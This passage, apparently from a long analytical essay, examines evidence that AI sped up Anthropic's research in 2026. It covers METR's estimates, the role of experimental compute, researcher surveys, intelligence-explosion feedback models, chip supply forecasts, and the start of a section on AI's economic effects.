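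A steeper trend can also be hard to tell from a single jump. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic introduced Mythos, a more capable line of models, and a one-off gain from Mythos would not mean that research had become permanently faster. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, redraws METR's chart with several trend lines. METR's trend since October 2025 is about 29 points a year, which puts the earlier rate at about 15. A jump at Mythos fits the scores quite well if the slope also becomes 1.63 times as steep, but a jump alone does not. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. The finding of a lasting acceleration therefore depends heavily on unreleased models that nobody outside the company can test.

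Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in April 2024, near the start of METR's earlier period, when the best score on Epoch's own index began rising 90% faster. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. AI could do far less research then, so a near-doubling of the pace is not enough to show that AI caused it. The earlier acceleration also means that METR measured the latest one against a period that was already fast.

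METR's overall conclusion draws on both AECI and the redacted evidence. Most staff who worked on the assessment judged that Anthropic was likely improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks, where AI has progressed fastest.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

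METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it calls this guess substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. It is more confident that the acceleration didn't come simply from Anthropic expanding its training compute faster than before. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the rest, so readers can see some of the scores behind the 1.9 figure but have to take the 80% guess largely on trust.

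The AI Futures Project's figure of about 1.7 for AI's own contribution comes from treating that contribution and everything else as two factors that multiply to give the total, so that an 80% share becomes an exponent:

1.9^0.8 ≈ 1.67 for AI, and 1.9^0.2 ≈ 1.14 for everything else

Multiplying 1.67 by 1.14 gives 1.9 again. Starting from METR's rounder figure of 2 gives 1.74 for AI, and adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1 gives 1.72. The result therefore depends little on the method but heavily on the inputs. AI's speed-up would be 1.4 at the low end of METR's confidence interval and 2.3 at the high end. It would also be 1.4 if AI accounted for only half of a total of 1.9.

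Anthropic's published estimates of the speedup from AI rose during the year. In April, the report that accompanied Mythos Preview put the effect "well short" of a sustained doubling, and said AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgement. In August, the public version of the company's risk report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

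Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold that is crossed if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if the automation of research is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

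Anthropic had an incentive to report a high number because it was about to sell shares and would gain from appearing to improve quickly, but it also had an incentive to report a low one because it was just under its own safety threshold. The result surprised some well-informed outsiders. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

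### Why workers must speed up more than progress does

To make progress 1.7 times as fast, AI must speed up researchers by much more than 1.7 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the relevant measure, *serial* uplift. A serial uplift of 4 means that AI helps a company as much as if all its technical staff, without AI, did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Working four times as fast would help more than having four times as many staff, because four people rarely get four times as much done as one.

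Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated uplift from the amount of code people write. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged (added to the company's shared code) about eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so Kwa used a standard economic formula that combines it with everything else:

U = M^β

U is the researcher's uplift, M is the factor by which code output increased, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If M is 8, β is 0.5, and AI helps only with coding, then U is 8^0.5, or about 2.83. Each of the three doublings in code output multiplies research output by only about 1.41, because the other half of the work has not grown.

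The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa found that the estimated uplift hardly changes if this assumption is wrong in either direction. If code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers would spend only 17% of their time coding, and AI would have to make them 23 times as fast at it for them to produce eight times as much code. Uplift would then be 2.75. If code is a very good substitute, they would spend 95% of their time coding at 4.2 times the old speed, and uplift would be 3.07.

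The calculation would fail if the rest of the work were a strict bottleneck, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's "sandwich" of deciding, executing and delivering. Researchers who spent half their time coding could then at most double their output, however fast AI wrote code, and would have no good reason to write eight times as much code. So either the extra code helps research, or people at Anthropic are producing a lot of code that adds little to it.

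There is some evidence for the second possibility. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. Ten developers in a 2025 METR trial added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central figure, which reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4. Also allowing for AI being less help with the most important code lowers the estimated uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. People also use AI to write code they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as elaborate displays of a project's progress, and some enjoy working with AI.

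These adjustments could be too small. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as human code and half of it is nearly useless, the eightfold increase in code shrinks to 2.7-fold and the uplift falls to about 1.6. But if AI also made researchers just 1.3 times as fast at everything besides coding, Kwa's original uplift estimate of 2.83 would rise to 3.22. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree with the modelling.

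Researchers also need *experimental compute*, the computation used to test ideas before a full training run. The final run is only the last step in a long search, as Denain and Wu explain for Epoch AI. Before it, companies run experiments at several scales, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Greenblatt suggests a formula for how labour and experimental compute combine:

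research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast (2.83^0.55). Doubling the speed would take an uplift of about 3.5.

Cotra adds that a new model also gets better because the company trains it with more computation, which faster research does not by itself increase. If better methods account for between half and two-thirds of the normal growth in capability, they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, with the higher figure applying if their share is half. The last row below uses the same assumption to calculate the overall pace from Kwa's figures.

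| What speeds up | How many times as much, or as fast |
|---|---|
| Code written per person | 8 |
| A researcher's work as a whole | 2.83 |
| Research into better methods | 1.77 |
| Growth in the capability of finished models | 1.4–1.5 |

These figures are for the second quarter of 2026, before METR's assessment began. Cotra worked backwards from the later result. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the doubling comes from AI, Cotra supposes that methods are improving two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute are about equally important, labour uplift must be roughly the square of that, or 4 to 9. Researchers also use up easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so keeping up the new pace takes ever more labour. Cotra's rough estimate of the uplift needed by now is 10, though much more or much less is also plausible.

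Kwa's estimate of 2.5 is far below Cotra's of 10. Newer models account for some of the gap, and Kwa's figure counts only help with coding. Even so, both estimates can be right only if uplift grew very quickly between the spring and October. If it did not, factors other than AI labour contributed more to the acceleration than METR thinks.

### More computing power for experiments

Tadepalli thinks the speedup came from experimental compute, the computation that researchers use to test ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but, as Tadepalli points out, it did not rule out faster growth in experimental compute. Greenblatt's model implies that twice as much experimental compute as the usual trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI's help to researchers stayed the same.

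Anthropic also had a good reason to expand its experimental compute. When AI helps researchers produce more ideas, each chip used to test them becomes more valuable. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the company should then increase experimental compute in proportion to AI uplift. If both grow by a factor of K, Greenblatt's formula gives K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K, with 55% of the credit going to labour and 45% to compute.

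Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by an AI model, reports the resulting split of METR's 80% into 44% for AI and 36% for experimental compute, with the remaining 20% unexplained. The summary also repeats several remarks from METR's interviews that Tadepalli uses as support. One researcher said people could "spam 10 ideas" and see what worked, and another said code was no longer a bottleneck, leaving only ideas and compute.

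The change in AI's share matters about as much as the choice of analysis behind the 1.9.

| Total acceleration in METR's analyses | AI's speed-up with an 80% share | AI's speed-up with a 44% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest) | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.31 | 1.16 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 2.9 (highest) | 2.34 | 1.60 |

With a 44% share, AI's contribution to the main estimate is close to the top of the range Greenblatt had expected before METR's report.

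Tadepalli inferred the growth in experimental compute from what a sensible company would do, without seeing Anthropic's figures. His calculation assumes that each extra unit of compute costs the same as the last. But Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them from training and paying customers, and both may get more expensive. He says AI's share would return to 80% if the cost of another unit rose about 2.5 times with each doubling. The share would also be higher if Anthropic had been slow to move chips into research, though he would be "shocked" if a leading company were not constantly reconsidering how to use them.

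Money was probably not the obstacle. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put Anthropic's revenue growth at about ten times a year, which would pay for many chips if the company could get them.

METR's staff had seen much more than Tadepalli, and their guess of 80% may already allow for experimental compute. They also said they expected no significant shortage of it over the following year. Tadepalli reads that as consistent with his view, since a company can avoid a shortage by buying more compute. Cotra's calculation can't resolve this disagreement because it assumes experimental compute stayed on its usual trend.

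The dispute is partly about what should count as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, the resulting gain depended on both AI and the chips. An estimate of what would have happened without AI should therefore credit AI with some of the gain from compute. The lower figure is the right one for estimating how fast research could go on a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli concludes from the lower figure that rules limiting experimental compute would slow progress more than METR's 80% suggests.

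### What researchers say about their own speed

Cotra's estimate of 10 is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, they used emoji to show how much the latest model had sped up their work, and the reported uplift reached 12 in October 2026. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence.

Tadepalli once used an uplift of 7 to explain METR's result, but now thinks even that is implausible. Under Greenblatt's formula, a company whose researchers were seven times as fast with AI would rather lose 91% of its experimental compute than give up AI. It would also rather dismiss 98% of its researchers, assuming that 49 times as many people would get only about seven times as much done. At an uplift of 12, the figures are 95% of the compute and more than 99% of the researchers. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject such trades if asked in those terms.

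OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. They estimated that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. Cutting compute by 30% would slow research to 0.7^0.45, or 85%, of its former speed. An uplift of about 1.3 would make up for that loss, and the headcount answer implies about the same uplift. According to Tadepalli, an uplift of that size would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%, though he expects the true uplift to be higher.

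The question about trade-offs is better than an emoji poll because it makes people think about what they would lose. But the 1.3 measures only the gain over GPT-5.2, which was already useful for research, so the gain over having no AI must be larger. The choice is also hypothetical, since few researchers have had to run a team on 30% less compute. The answers therefore give good reason to doubt the figure of 12, but don't establish that 1.3 is right.

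Surveys that ask people how much AI has raised their productivity tend to have predictable errors. Tadepalli wrote his first review of METR's report in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a full working week without AI. That is a fivefold gain, but it comes from one short stretch of work that suited AI well. He also suspects that people who readily report being 12 times as productive would hesitate to call it an increase of 1,100%.

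Earlier in the year, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its AI was not close to automating research. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. So surveys can be weak evidence for low estimates as well as high ones.

In a survey that spring, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and *value*, meaning what respondents, their teams or their managers would find valuable. The distinction matters because someone can finish a task ten times as fast even if it was hardly worth doing. METR's respondents reported an average uplift of about 2, according to Kwa. The median in Anthropic's own survey in March 2026 was 4, which Greenblatt thought very unlikely to be true in the serial sense.

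### Trials of developers' productivity

Randomised trials avoid relying on people's impressions. METR ran its first between February and June 2025, randomly deciding for each task whether experienced open-source developers could use AI. AI made them about 20% slower, although they thought it had made them about 20% faster. People still cite this result, but it describes tools from early 2025 and developers who had little practice with them.

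METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. By February 2026, it had concluded that the results were too unreliable to show how much AI was helping. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Many developers would no longer take part if they had to do some of their work without AI. Those who stayed probably had less to gain from AI, so the trial was likely to underestimate the speed-up. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which also changed who took part. It also could not measure time accurately for people running several AI agents at once.

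The refusals are weak evidence that developers had come to value AI, though the first trial showed that people can value a tool that slows them down. Because of the refusals, METR compared two AI models in its November 2026 experiment, so nobody had to work without AI. A series of such comparisons could track how uplift changes from one model to the next, but it would still need an estimate of the first model's uplift. None of these trials has measured research inside an AI company.

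### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other companies' figures look less dramatic than Anthropic's. In October, OpenAI's agents still could not finish most of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without help. Tadepalli thinks the research automation results in Google DeepMind's safety report for Gemini 4 look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. These results don't measure how fast either company is progressing compared with its own past, so the three companies can't be ranked.

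Tadepalli also points to how quickly DeepMind caught up. Some observers, including him, had stopped counting it as a leading laboratory because they assumed stronger internal models would keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. Six months before he wrote in late November, DeepMind's best public model was far behind theirs. Two new Gemini models, Carbon and Neon, have since done very well on benchmarks. He argues that if AI's help with research were the main driver of progress, a company with weaker AI should have fallen further behind.

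This is better evidence against one company pulling ahead of the others than against a general speed-up. DeepMind's researchers have capable AI too, and if AI sped up research more at every laboratory, their relative positions would stay much the same. DeepMind may also have had more chips or found better methods. Tadepalli accepts that DeepMind is probably still behind on the unreleased models that companies use for their own research.

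## Whether faster research would lead on to AI that surpasses experts in every field

Even if AI has nearly doubled the pace of Anthropic's research, the gain could level off. Researchers use up the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work. Progress keeps accelerating only if better AI supplies extra research faster than ideas get harder to find; otherwise, automation speeds up a company's progress only temporarily. Even a lasting acceleration in AI research would not by itself produce AI that surpasses lawyers, doctors and managers at their own work.

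### The feedback equation

Economists model this with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies it to AI:

improvement in A per year = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of AI software, which most studies measure as efficiency, or how much AI can do with a given amount of computation. R is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the overall speed. λ is 1 if added effort counts fully, and less than 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed team would improve software by the same percentage every year. The higher β is, the faster that percentage shrinks.

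The ratio λ ÷ β, called *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling that total makes software four times as efficient.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 1.2, the next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, times as much research as the last one, so twice as many researchers finish it in 1.78 ÷ 2 = 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.7, the next doubling takes 2.69 times as much research and 1.35 times as long.

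The table shows how these differences build up over ten doublings, which make software about 1,000 times as efficient. Its starting figure of four months for the first doubling is only illustrative.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 17.8 years |
| 1 | 1 | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.1 years |
| 3 | 0.63 | 11 months |

In this equation, progress speeds up without limit only if r is above 1, but r matters less at the start. The first three doublings take about 11 months if r is 1.2 and 17 months if it is 0.7. So even a feedback loop that must eventually weaken could make software eight times as efficient in under a year and a half. Forecasts about 2027 and 2028 depend heavily on how fast research goes when AI first takes it over.

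The loop would have to slow down eventually even if r started above 1, because software can't become infinitely efficient. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated about a 60% chance that, before then, better software alone would squeeze more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would squeeze in more than ten. Erdil's doubts about ten years of progress in six months are therefore compatible with their view, although they take a large acceleration much more seriously than he does.

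### What past progress implies about r

When progress is steady, r equals the number of times software efficiency doubles in a year divided by the number of times research effort doubles. Tadepalli estimates that software efficiency has doubled about 1.33 times a year and the research workforce at leading companies about 1.24 times, which gives an r of 1.07.

In their Epoch AI article *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) instead measured research effort by the number of published papers. Erdil and two colleagues had earlier studied chess programs, while Davidson and Daniel Eth compared several areas of software. Tadepalli lists all these results.

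| Estimate | What it measures | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several areas of software | None given | 1–4 |

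Most of the central figures are a little above 1, and most of the ranges extend below it. The highest central figure is for language models, the most relevant field, but it relies on a poor measure of effort. It counts papers on language, which misses ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" that language models borrowed from computer vision. When Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's staff and computing budget instead, the growth rates of those inputs implied an r of about 0.96. That measure leaves out university research, which probably grew more slowly, so the true r could be higher.

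Researchers disagree even more about how fast efficiency has grown. Tadepalli combines four estimates. Used alone, one based on the falling price of running models that score equally well on a science test would put r at 1.36, while another would put it at 0.1. The lower figure comes from the work of Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run contributed a factor of 2,700, and only the remaining 2.6-fold gain would have appeared at any scale.

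If future improvements are like that, better ideas will help much less once training runs stop growing. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses another explanation, which is that researchers may have found methods that suit ever-larger training runs because they knew larger runs were coming. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have had more reason to look for methods that work well on those chips. Nobody has yet tested how much they would find.

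The equation also implies that enough weak researchers can match a brilliant one. Tadepalli points out that, by this logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model therefore separates the share of research tasks AI can do from the amount of research it does per chip. Both have to improve fast enough. If AI does more research per chip but still can't do certain tasks, the work has to wait for people to do them. If it learns every task but does no more research per chip, the company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks.

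Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast the share of tasks AI can do is growing. This gives a return of 3.45, far above the required 1, although the range is 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency is much closer to its threshold. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations, and in another 37% only efficiency fell short. He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs are poor and the model leaves out computing power for experiments. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty in the result, more than knowing everything else in the model would.

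Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much each new model must increase research effort for the loop to sustain itself. They take r to be 1 and find that multiplying effective training compute by 2.72 adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Those 6.5 points must also multiply research effort by about 2.72, or roughly 15% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. If AI didn't help researchers at all then and made them four times as productive by the spring of 2026, each point added about 9%. At 15% a point, they would have become about nine times as productive.

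Cunningham and colleagues think even a fourfold uplift is an overestimate, so by this measure the loop was not sustaining itself. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect each point to be worth more as AI gets better at research. Staff at Anthropic informally reported much higher uplift by October. The loop may be approaching the threshold, but no public measurement shows that it has crossed.

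### Can more researchers make up for too few chips?

All these values of r assume that a company can turn extra AI researchers into extra research. But many ideas need a trial run, and a million AI researchers could spend most of their time waiting for chips to run them on. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity between labour and compute is 2, companies use about 2% more compute per worker when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute.

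If the elasticity is above 1, labour can largely substitute for compute, but if it is below 1, adding labour eventually stops helping. Suppose the two are equally important at first, and AI multiplies labour by 1,000 while the stock of chips stays the same.

| Elasticity | How many times as much research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 |

The 2.58 comes from Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which uses data they collected on wages, staff and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This suggests labour and compute are good substitutes.

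However, the leading models also grew enormously, and testing an idea properly may require a model nearly as large as the best ones. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many such experiments a company could afford, instead of its raw computing power, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. An explosion would then require returns so strong that a fixed team of people could set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

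Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both rest on 27 yearly observations of four companies, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs.

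Ho and Whitfill also consider the middle case, an elasticity of 1, where extra labour always helps but only in proportion to its share of research spending. They estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of that spending, so r falls by a factor of three when the stock of chips is fixed. Their estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63, and each doubling takes about 1.5 times as long as the last. But this result is sensitive to how much compute matters. With Greenblatt's figure of 45% for the importance of experimental compute, r would fall only to 1.04, and the loop would just about sustain itself.

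Better AI researchers could ease the shortage by choosing their experiments well and by testing ideas on smaller models, if results from small models carry over to large ones. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing directly whether they do. They also propose giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing their progress, which would be much better evidence than four companies' accounts.

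Some steps take time however many chips and researchers a company has. Ho and Whitfill note that even an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers couldn't make unlimited progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. In August, the AI Futures Project changed its model to include the time a company needs to train a new AI with its improved methods. According to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), this made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also set a minimum of six months between Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for unforeseen delays.

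AI may also be much better at improving some parts of its software than others. Suppose a model's computation is split equally between two necessary processes, and AI eliminates nearly all the computation one of them needs. Total computation falls by only about half, and improving that process further achieves almost nothing. Similarly, a program that already uses a chip at half its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI is likely to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until there is a breakthrough in the part AI can't yet improve. A company in the middle of a growth spurt would find it hard to distinguish the spurt from the start of a lasting acceleration.

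### Chips, power and money to 2030

Companies are buying chips very quickly, so the stock isn't fixed. Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the world to add about 30 gigawatts of AI computing capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028. He gave these forecasts in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (2026), an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. New chips also do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation.

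OpenAI and Anthropic each began 2026 with about 2 gigawatts of capacity or slightly less, and Dylan Patel expects each to end the year with more than 5. They have grown faster than the world's supply by taking a larger share of it. Their combined share of new capacity is about 30% in 2026 and should reach half by the end of 2027, but it can't keep rising forever. If the two companies start 2027 with 10 gigawatts between them and take 45% of new capacity that year and 75% in 2028, they will have about 33 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and 85 a year later. To triple again in 2029, they would need another 170 gigawatts, more than twice what Patel expects the whole world to add in 2028.

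Taking 75% of new capacity would already be difficult. Dylan Patel thinks the two companies would have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt, up from $10–15 million now. They can afford high prices because their best models earn so much, but if they hold back a model for safety reasons, they earn less and are less able to outbid other buyers.

Chip production can't respond quickly to higher prices. Making the most advanced chips requires lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, and those machines need mirrors from the German firm Carl Zeiss. Dylan Patel expects ASML to make about 100 of these machines in 2030. Earlier in 2026, people at Zeiss didn't expect to need to make enough mirrors for even that many. Patel thinks $10 billion would persuade the company to expand faster, but he doesn't expect anyone to provide it in the next few years because so many other parts of the supply chain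 also need capital.

Money is tight even at this scale. He estimates that investment in AI infrastructure will be a little over $1 trillion in 2026 and about $2 trillion in 2027, while the leading AI companies will earn only hundreds of billions. Investors and lenders have to cover the difference, and they could lose confidence. Electricity and local politics are also obstacles. Some data centres are waiting for gas turbines, and Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

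These forecasts come from one analyst, whose firm sells research to the industry. They suggest that computing power at the leading companies will keep growing very fast until about the end of 2028, then slow down unless chip production expands much more than he expects. If a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) arrived in 2027, its owner would have roughly the chips it had already ordered, which would limit a sudden explosion. But those orders would still roughly triple the company's computing capacity within a year, so an r calculated for a fixed stock of chips is too pessimistic for this period. A SAR that arrived in 2030 might get less help from new hardware.

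### From AI research to every other field

Even if the loop overcomes all this and produces an AI researcher far better than any person (a SAR), TED-AI would still have to beat top experts at virtually everything else. The AI Futures Project expects TED-AI to follow quickly. Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Because TED-AI would also have to be superb at AI research, their estimate implies at least the same chance that, if a SAR arrives in 2027, TED-AI follows by the end of that year.

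Tadepalli points out that METR's assessment of Anthropic covers only the pace of AI research, so it doesn't help in judging whether faster research would lead to AI that surpasses experts in every field. He thinks an obstacle to this is plausible, particularly for work whose quality is hard to define, but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position.

AI research is an unusually easy field for AI to practise in. A researcher can change a training method, run it and get a score within hours or days, and a computer can repeat this thousands of times. But a lawyer may wait years for a court to decide a case, and even then can't find out whether another strategy would have worked. A manager's decisions depend on people whose reactions no one can simulate accurately.

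Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from *broad* capability, which produces value in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop depends only on narrow capability, so AI could get better at AI research, mathematics and programming at an accelerating pace while improving slowly at everything else. They think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all fields.

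Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has similar doubts, although he is enthusiastic about automating research. He advises researchers to take themselves out of the loop wherever a computer can score the result. But in remarks that The Decoder reported in March 2026, he said that AI does worse at "anything that feels softer", and he doesn't expect gains in programming to carry over smoothly to other areas. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by Narayanan and Kapoor's group, goes further. It accepts that AI could speed up narrow tasks such as making models more efficient, but doubts that this would lead to broad self-improvement.

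The best reply is that a superhuman AI researcher could work on how models learn. Current models need far more examples than people do, but people show that a system can become an expert without reading most of the internet. Cunningham and colleagues, who are otherwise cautious about this step, accept that a narrow system might discover an algorithm that learns from very little data and keeps learning while in use. Progress in AI research could then quickly lead to progress in other fields. Kokotajlo expects something like this, and predicts that AI's weaknesses will disappear.

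The reply is stronger than it first appears because TED-AI has to beat only human experts, who also learn from slow and messy feedback. A surgeon or a negotiator becomes excellent after perhaps ten or twenty years of work. If an AI could learn from experience as well as they do, and its copies could pool what they learned, 1,000 copies would together gain about 83 years of experience in a month, so the AI would not need decades to catch up.

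It would still need that month of real work, and clients willing to provide it. Running many copies can't shorten a process that takes five years to give a result, although the copies can observe many such processes at once. Better learning can't recover information that nobody recorded, such as why a firm's best customers stayed. A SAR would also need a way to tell whether its new method worked. It could test how quickly a model learns an unfamiliar game or programming language, but success there might not carry over to running a company.

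A SAR would be some evidence of broader ability, since by definition it could choose good research directions without human help. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's models of the previous year. But experiments can show whether such decisions were right, so AI could learn good judgement in research and still be unable to learn it where no quick test exists.

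The AI Futures Project's model doesn't resolve the question either, because it assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland guesses that treating data separately would push the dates back a little. A small delay seems reasonable for programming, where companies can easily generate practice problems, but the delay could be much longer in fields where they can't. TED-AI could arrive within months of a SAR, but that depends on a breakthrough in learning that faster AI research doesn't guarantee.

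### What to look for in 2027

If software efficiency doubled faster and faster while a company's experimental compute grew no faster than usual, that would be evidence of a self-sustaining loop. By Cunningham and colleagues' measure, such a loop also requires each new ECI point to make research at least 15% more productive. If efficiency gains instead rise and fall with the supply of chips, or AI produces thousands of promising ideas that wait months to be tested, compute is the main limit. Outsiders could tell these cases apart only if companies published how they divide their computing power, which they rarely do.

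The most informative evidence on whether progress would extend to other fields would be a model that learns an unfamiliar job from a few weeks of experience and then matches top professionals, as judged by experts who don't know which work is whose. The model's developer should have had little training data for the job and no automatic way to score the results, as might be the case for negotiating contracts or managing a construction project. Success at several such jobs would strongly favour Kokotajlo's view. Erdil's view would gain support if AI took over nearly all of a laboratory's research in 2027 but improved at this kind of work no faster than it had in 2026.

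## Whether capable AI would change the economy quickly

If AI comes to surpass experts in most fields, how fast the economy grows will depend on how much work AI takes over and how much the work left to people holds back the rest. Most economists who have made forecasts expect modest effects, even from AI far better than today's.

### From tasks to productivity

Economists often treat an economy as a list of tasks. If AI makes some of them cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy times the average saving on them. This is a version of *Hulten's theorem*. For example, if tasks that account for 10% of all costs become 30% cheaper, the economy can produce about 3% more with the same labour and capital.

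Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used the rule to estimate what AI would add to American productivity over ten years. Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, first circulated the paper in April 2024. The calculation in that draft needs four inputs:

- AI can affect tasks that make up about 20% of the economy's work.
- Firms will find it profitable to use AI on 23% of that work within ten years.
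- AI cuts the labour cost of those tasks by 27%.
- Labour accounts for about 57% of what the tasks cost.

Multiplying them gives the total gain:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.0071

That is 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. The draft's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gives this as an upper limit. Acemoglu expected less because the early evidence came from easy-to-learn tasks, while other tasks depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success for AI to learn from.

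AI progress has made the first three inputs out of date. The 20% comes from ratings of what models like GPT-4 could help with. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for a system that did only one job. The developer of a general-purpose model can instead spread its cost over millions of users. The 27% is the average of two experiments with early AI assistants, which found savings of 14% and 40%.

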